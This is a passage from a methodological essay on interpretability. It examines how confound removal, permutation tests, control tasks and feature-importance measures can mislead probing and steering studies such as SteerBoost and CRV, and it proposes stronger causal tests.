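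The same caution applies to one of Steier's own conclusions. On the residual of the ANI-2x model, a small neural network predicted the HOMO-LUMO gap, an electronic property, with an R² of 0.784, while ridge regression reached 0.331. Steier attributes the difference to geometric information that a linear probe cannot recover. Some of the difference may come from composition, since even a linear model can use composition to explain 39% of the variance in the HOMO-LUMO gap.

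Removing the variable can also write it into the features. Suppose 100 rows fall into two equal classes, and an uninformative column contains a 1 in one row of the first class, a 1 in three rows of the second, and 0 everywhere else. Removing the class variable by linear regression subtracts each class's average, which is 0.02 for the first and 0.06 for the second. This changes no value by more than 0.06, but the zeros become −0.02 in the first class and −0.06 in the second, so one threshold at −0.04 separates nearly all the rows by class.

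Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated this on real bank customer data, using the outcome itself as the variable to remove. This is an artificial worst case, since applying the removal to test rows requires knowing their outcomes. A two-level decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after removal. They then shuffled every feature so that it contained no information about the outcome. The AUROC was 0.48 before removal and 0.99 after, so the removal must have supplied the signal.

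Decision trees and random forests were the most susceptible of the methods tested, while logistic regression lost accuracy after confound removal, as it should. With milder simulated confounds, performance rose on five of ten data sets. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a probable real case, in which predictions of cognitive test scores were slightly better after age, sex and education were removed.

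Steier's check on atomic mass resembles the artificial worst case, because composition determines the target and is also the variable removed. Shuffling the activations across molecules before removing composition would show whether the procedure leaks composition into the activations. Steier's twelve robustness checks do not include this test, so leakage may have contributed to the trees' scores, along with the nonlinear information left after the removal.

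Researchers should not try to rule out vector length by regressing it out of SteerBoost's features and retraining the trees, because a high score afterwards would be hard to interpret.

### Baselines and matched pairs

Several controls can narrow down what a predictor relies on:

| Control | Explanation that it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without activations | Strength, vector length, step number or text length explains the score | Clues in the wording |
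| Text-only baseline | The visible text explains the score | Clues that the text classifier was too weak to find |
| Matched pairs | Anything that both members of a pair share explains the score | Anything else that differs between them |
| Permutation test | The score is due to chance | Every spurious feature |
| Control task | The predictor memorises a label for each identity | Confounds other than identity |
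| Added value over output signals | The activations only duplicate the output | Whether the extra information comes from the mechanism |

Matched pairs are a good alternative to subtracting a confound, because they hold it fixed whether its influence is linear or not. Steier used 38,784 pairs of isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, and trained a logistic regression to predict which molecule in each pair had the larger HOMO-LUMO gap. Its accuracy was 52.5%, close to chance, using the composition part of the activations, and between 66.5% and 94.6% using the residual, depending on the model. This is much more convincing evidence of geometric information than the trees' scores on the residual.

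Researchers could run a similar test on the steering data. For a given concept and strength, they could pair a prompt on which steering succeeded with one on which it failed, and count how often SteerBoost gives the successful attempt the higher probability. Vector length and strength are the same for both attempts, so SteerBoost can't use either to tell them apart. Some prompts may be easier to steer for every concept, so the test also needs a baseline that uses only the prompt.

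Researchers could test CRV by pairing a wrong arithmetic step with a correct one that has the same operation and step number and a similar amount of preceding text. If the classifier still ranked the wrong steps higher, neither trivial steps nor graph size could explain the result.

### Random labels

A permutation test shuffles the labels and repeats the whole training procedure many times to measure how high the score can get by chance. Jalal-Kamali's probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it could have fitted its training data perfectly whatever the labels were. The test used 200 shuffled runs per layer and chose the penalty strength anew in each run. From layer 16 onward, accuracy with the real labels was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

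This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a spurious feature would pass the test just as easily. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature, whether or not that link is stable. When the data have many rows per concept, shuffling single rows also destroys the similarity between neighbouring strengths, which can make a weak result look significant.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use random labels to measure memorisation instead. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might always be a preposition. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

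selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have done nearly as well on the real task by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left the real accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, did not help. Memorised words recur in held-out sentences, so memorising them does not show up as overfitting.

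Researchers could build a control task for SteerBoost by shuffling the outcomes between concepts. For example, emojis might keep their own activations but receive the outcomes of sarcasm for each prompt and strength. The shuffled outcomes would still run from too weak to too strong as strength increased, so strength alone would predict some of them. If SteerBoost did much better than strength alone on seen concepts, it would have to be identifying the concepts and predicting their new outcomes from memorised examples. A high score would show that the trees can memorise concepts, but not that they do so on the real task.

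Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, noting that a lookup table can solve them for every word in the training set. The table returns a word's training label, or the most common label if the word is new. If 5% of test words are new and the most common label covers 15% of them, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 96%. The control score therefore depends heavily on how many words or concepts the training and test sets share. For concepts that the trees have never seen, the score should show no memorisation.

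*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the language model with a randomly initialised one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on how easily the probe can identify a word from the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Low selectivity is a warning sign, but it does not prove that a predictor is spurious. Barez and colleagues similarly describe it as leaving open whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

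### Added value over the output

Researchers usually compare probes with single output signals, such as the probability of the answer. Li and colleagues set a harder test by combining five kinds of information that need no activations: the answer itself, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and generation signals, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They trained one logistic regression on each kind and another to combine the five scores. Then they added the score of a hidden-state probe as a sixth input and measured how much the AUROC improved.

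The tasks were the catalogue identifiers and a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The table's last column gives the improvement as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1.

| Model and task | Output signals | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
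| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

The hidden states look strongest on identifiers when tested alone, but they add the least to the baseline there, partly because it is already close to perfect. The improvement is a similar share of the remaining distance to a perfect score in all four rows, so Llama's gains of 0.004 and 0.039 differ mainly because one baseline had much less room to improve.

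The gain also depends on how complete the baseline is. In the first version of the multiple-choice test, the baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the model's full response, and the gain for Llama was 0.060. Llama usually explained its answers, and adding those explanations to the baseline cut its gain to 0.039. Qwen usually gave only a letter, and its gain hardly changed.

Li and colleagues also tried XGBoost on Qwen's hidden states. On identifiers, XGBoost added 0.0021, compared with 0.0016 for the original logistic regression, but a logistic regression with a wider choice of penalties matched XGBoost. On multiple choice, XGBoost added 0.023 and logistic regression added 0.029. XGBoost was therefore no better than logistic regression at extracting what the output signals had missed.

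Hidden states may track the mechanism even if adding them to the baseline improves prediction only slightly. The same computation produces the text and the token probabilities, so a probe that measured the mechanism directly could still share much of its information with them. A large improvement could come from an identity marker that the baseline lacks, so it doesn't prove that the hidden states track the mechanism.

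For SteerBoost, a comparable baseline would combine the prompt, the concept's name, the strength, the vector length, and the first six tokens with their probabilities. SteerBoost outperforms strength and vector length on unseen concepts, but it is unknown how much of that lead would remain if the baseline also included the six tokens. Testing this would require no new steered responses.

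## What feature importance and interventions show about mechanism

Researchers often explain a model's behaviour by looking at which features the trees use. The argument runs as follows:

1. The features have plain meanings.
2. The trees rely heavily on some of them.
3. The trees predict the outcome well.
4. Therefore, those features explain why the outcome occurs.

Fan and colleagues reason this way when they conclude from split gain that the direction of the shift is the "primary determinant" of the steering outcome.

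The features have simple formulas, but each can still measure several things at once, such as the effect of steering and the wording of the text. The trees predict fairly well, at least on data like their training data. It is harder to say how much they rely on a given feature, because the usual importance measures quantify different things.

### Four measures of importance

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
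|---|---|---|
| Gain | Add up the gains of all splits on a column | Which columns reduced the training loss? |
| Permutation | Shuffle one column and measure how much the error rises | How much do the finished trees depend on this column? |
| Retraining | Train new trees without the column and measure how much the error rises | Does the column add anything that the others lack? |
| Shapley value | Add the columns one at a time in every possible order, and average the improvement when this one joins | What is a fair share of the credit for this column? |

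"Gain" can mean the average gain per split or the total over all splits. The documentation of eli5, a Python library for explaining predictions, lists the average as XGBoost's default. A column with 100 splits of gain 1 has a higher total than a column with one split of gain 5, but a lower average.

Shapley values also come in several versions. One version retrains the trees on every subset of columns, which measures the information in the columns. Software for trees usually keeps the trees fixed and divides a single prediction among the columns, which measures how those trees use them.

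### Two identical columns

Suppose a quantity x is +1 or −1 equally often, the outcome equals x, and columns A and B are both copies of x. Without A and B, the best guess is 0, which has a mean squared error of 1. With them, the trees can predict perfectly by splitting only on A, only on B, or on both. The table compares two such sets of trees.

| Measure | A and B, if the trees use only A | A and B, if they use both equally | Both columns together |
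|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gain | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% | 100% |
| Extra error after permuting | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| Extra error after retraining | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, with retraining | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

Both sets of trees make the same predictions on every real row, so the division of gain between A and B is arbitrary. If the trees use both columns, permuting either one understates what they share, because the other still supplies half of the prediction. Retraining gives each column an importance of zero, since the new trees simply use the other one. Only removing or shuffling both columns together shows that the pair matters. (Shuffling them raises the error by 2 instead of 1 because the old trees are now confidently wrong half the time, while retrained trees would guess 0.)

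SteerBoost's table contains exact copies of this kind. At the steered layer, DeviationNorm is the same at every token, so its values at the four tokens and their mean, maximum and minimum form seven columns that are identical apart from rounding. XGBoost breaks exact ties in favour of the earlier column, so if the columns run from the first token to the sixth, the first token gets all the credit. This can explain only a little of the concentration of gain on early tokens, because DeviationNorm has a modest share of the total. However, near-copies at later tokens may also lose credit. Retraining SteerBoost on only the fourth and sixth tokens would test whether the early tokens contain information that the later ones lack.

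### Adding up gain over a group

Feature groups with many columns tend to look important when researchers add up the gain. If steering strength has one column with a gain of 30, and DeviationAlignment has 76 columns with a gain of 1 each, DeviationAlignment has the higher total (76 versus 30) but the lower average (1 versus 30). This is why strength and vector length look minor when Fan and colleagues sum the gain and more important when they average it.

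Averaging has the opposite fault, because useless or redundant columns lower a group's score. If a single DeviationAlignment column had a gain of 76 and the others had none, the group's average would still be 1. Retraining without the whole group avoids the choice between sums and averages. Fan and colleagues trained on each group alone, which measures how well the group performs by itself, not how much performance would drop if it were removed from the full table. Zhao and colleagues left out whole families of graph statistics, so their results measure that drop more directly.

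### Biases of gain and permutation

Gain favours columns that offer many places to split, because the best of many candidates is more likely to look good by chance. A column with two categories allows one split, while one with twenty unordered categories allows 524,287. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) simulated 120 rows with five columns, of which only the one with two categories was related to the outcome. In the simulation with the strongest relationship, the outcome was positive in 30% of one category and 70% of the other, but an impurity-based importance similar to gain still failed to identify that column and favoured the continuous one and those with many categories.

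Permutation importance did better in the same simulation. It ranked the informative column first in 96% of runs when the relationship was strong, but in only 23% when the two rates were 45% and 55%. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. A forest that chooses its splits with statistical tests raised the 96% to 99% and the 23% to 37%.

Boosted trees have the same problem. In *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023) prove that without penalties such as λ and γ, a split's gain on the training data is never negative, even if the column is pure noise. In their example, a weakly informative binary column had a lower total gain than two noise columns, one with six categories and one continuous. They propose choosing splits on one set of rows and measuring the gain partly on another, so that a useless column scores zero on average.

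This bias is probably small for SteerBoost's strongest features, because the training data have so many rows. It may matter more for columns that mainly distinguish concepts, since there are only 120 training concepts. It could also affect CRV on Boolean logic, where the training data contain only about 200 errors.

Permutation can create combinations of values that never occur in real data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of shuffling pregnancy status in a table that also includes sex, which produces pregnant men. In SteerBoost's table, shuffling strength would pair very weak steering with a large movement that only strong steering could have produced. The trees were not trained on any rows near such a case, so their prediction for it is weak evidence of how they use strength on real rows.

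Hooker and Mentch demonstrate the problem with ten features, five of which have the same true effect on the outcome. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, permutation ranked them above the other three in random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a 20% larger coefficient. Permutation ranked the features correctly for linear models, which extrapolate correctly in this simulation because the true relationship is linear. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also blame extrapolation and propose methods that reduce or eliminate it.

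Retraining avoids impossible rows but lowers the importance of correlated features. In a linear model, the importance of a feature after retraining is proportional to the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. With a correlation of 0.9, that part is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of correlated features together as the most reliable check.

Whether extra credit for correlated features is a fault depends on the purpose. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* notes that it can help in genetics, where a group of correlated markers may point to the right region of the genome. It helps less in deciding which of several correlated measurements reflects the mechanism.

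*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the difference with hospital data. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths because they treat sicker patients, and the link disappears when researchers compare patients who are equally ill. Shuffling complication rates only among hospitals with similar patients would show that the rates add little to predictions of deaths. But this works only if the table includes severity of illness; otherwise, complications will look important by any of these measures.

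### Use, information and cause

Three claims about a feature are easy to confuse:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Use: the predictor's output depends on the feature | Change the feature's value in the table and see whether the predictions change |
| Information: the feature helps to predict the outcome | Train a predictor with it and score new cases |
| Cause: what the feature measures inside the model produces the outcome | Change it inside the model and see whether the outcome changes |

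Suppose one component of a model determines whether an answer contains emojis, and a second component copies the first one's value but affects nothing later. Trees trained only on the copy would predict emojis perfectly, and any importance measure would assign all the importance to the copy. But setting the copy to zero inside the model would not change the answers, while setting the original to zero would.

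The steering data contain the reverse case, a cause with low importance. Fan and colleagues ran every prompt and concept at every strength and kept everything else the same, so their data already show that strength affects the outcome. Yet its total gain is low. Strength affects the response by shifting the activations, and the trees can split on measurements of that shift instead.

Testing whether the direction of the shift matters more than its size would require changing each separately. Suppose the steering vector is (2, 0, 0) and the shift at a later layer is (3, 4, 0). While the model generates, researchers could replace this shift with one of three alternatives that are all equally far from it:

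| Shift | Length | Alignment with the vector | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| New alignment: (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 0.8 | 1.41 |
| New length: (3.85, 5.13, 0) | 6.41 | 0.6 | 1.41 |
| Control: (3, 3.75, 1.39) | 5 | 0.6 | 1.41 |

If alignment matters more than length, changing the alignment should affect the response more than changing the length. The control shows how much any disturbance of this size affects the response. Researchers would need to repeat the test at several layers, since a single layer might not matter much, and with larger and smaller changes.

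### Features that detect, predict or produce a behaviour

Internal features that respond to a behaviour in existing text (detection features) may not predict whether the behaviour will occur later, as prediction features do. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They studied six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in models that reason at length before answering. They labelled each sentence of a response by restarting the model from that point at least ten times and recording how often the behaviour occurred.

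A linear probe trained on activations from the whole response predicted with 64% to 91% accuracy whether the behaviour was more likely than not. A probe trained only on final answers, where the behaviour was already visible, was much worse at predicting it during the reasoning. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and nearly disappeared in the answer.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent detection and prediction separately. Another possible explanation is that a probe trained only on final answers transfers poorly to the middle of the reasoning, where activations differ in many other ways. The comparison does show that a probe that detects a behaviour well may not predict it well. This matters for SteerBoost, which learns to predict later outcomes from alignment with steering vectors. These vectors usually come from texts that already show the concept, as in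 ordinary detection, so they may mainly detect the concept.

Kortukov and colleagues also used a probe to control the models. At each step, the model wrote ten candidate sentences, and they kept the one whose activations best predicted the desired behaviour. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this lowered the share of answers that preferred a smaller immediate reward from 46% to 5%, or raised it to 89%, depending on which behaviour they wanted. The method changes the text and never edits the activations, so its success does not show that the behaviour is caused by the feature the probe uses. A text classifier that predicted the outcome equally well could be used to select sentences in the same way.

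In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) intervened on 6,800 sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens it should promote according to its weights. An input score measured how often the feature responded to those tokens in text, and an output score measured how much amplifying the feature promoted them in the model's output. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school".

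Removing features with low output scores raised the average number of target tokens per response from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing random features made no significant difference. Part of this gain is built in, because the output score and the measure of success use the same tokens. On the AXBENCH benchmark, filtering raised the steering score at layer 20 of the larger model from 0.293 to 0.546, still below the 1.075 for plain prompting. Filtering probably also removed the concepts linked to the discarded features, so the remaining concepts may have been easier to steer by any method.

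*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer it. Likewise, a feature with a high importance score in a tree ensemble is a reasonable candidate for an intervention, but the intervention may still fail.

### The two corrected reasoning errors

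Zhao and colleagues went beyond importance scores when they corrected two arithmetic errors by changing the activation of a multiplication feature. They call this "closed-loop evidence" that the structural signatures found by CRV are causally involved in errors, but also describe it as a proof of concept. The corrections show that, in these two solutions, changing one feature was enough to change the next step. An attribution graph cannot show this, because a multiplication feature active at the end of a step might only reflect the multiplication the model has just written.

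The corrections do not show how often the method works. Even if the two hand-picked cases had been a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 16% to 100%.

It is also unclear whether the choice of feature mattered. Llama 3.1 8B rarely fails on expressions as short as the one in the first correction, so its errors on them may be marginal enough that many small disturbances would reverse them. Changing random features would test this. Suppressing a multiplication feature might also stop the model from multiplying when it should, in which case the feature would control multiplication in general and not be a specific cause of errors. The experiments also did not test the graph statistics themselves, because changing one feature's activation is not the same as changing a graph's density or path length.

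### A stronger test

A stronger test would fix the rule for choosing features in advance and apply it to many errors:

1. Train the trees on one set of problems. Choose a rule for getting from the trees to a feature, such as finding the layer whose statistics raise the error score most, then taking the most influential feature in that layer.
2. Collect errors from new problems and apply the rule to each one. Change the chosen feature by a fixed recipe, such as setting it to zero.
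3. Rerun the same errors with random features from the same layer that have similar activations and influence on the output.
4. Rerun them again with the most influential feature in the whole graph, chosen without the trees.
5. Make the same changes in correct steps and count how many become wrong.

Suppose the rule corrected 40% of 200 errors and the random features corrected 25%. If the two sets of results were independent, the 15-point difference would have a standard error of 4.6 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. If choosing the most influential feature without the trees also corrected 40%, the trees would have added nothing. The arithmetic test set contains about 370 wrong steps, which is enough for an experiment of this size.

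Researchers can delete information from the activations instead of changing a single feature. In amnesic probing, they remove the directions that a probe uses to predict a property and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This needs a similar control, because deleting random directions can change behaviour too. Steier's experiments on molecules showed that linear removal can leave a property in a nonlinear form, so the model may still be using the property even if its behaviour stays the same.

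### Predictors that only save computation

None of this matters much if people use a predictor only to save computation. When SteerBoost searches for a steering strength, a wrong prediction wastes some computation or makes the search miss a strength that works, but the judge still rejects failed responses. A spurious feature is useful for this purpose as long as it keeps predicting the outcome. Fan and colleagues present SteerBoost as a way both to save computation and to understand steering, and only the second use needs evidence about mechanism.

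Knowing the mechanism could still help users judge whether the predictor will work on a new model or in a new setting, where a spurious correlation may not hold. They can also check this directly, for example by generating full responses at a few randomly chosen strengths for each new concept and comparing the judge's labels with SteerBoost's predictions. The strengths should be random because testing only the recommended ones would never reveal working strengths that the predictor had ruled out.
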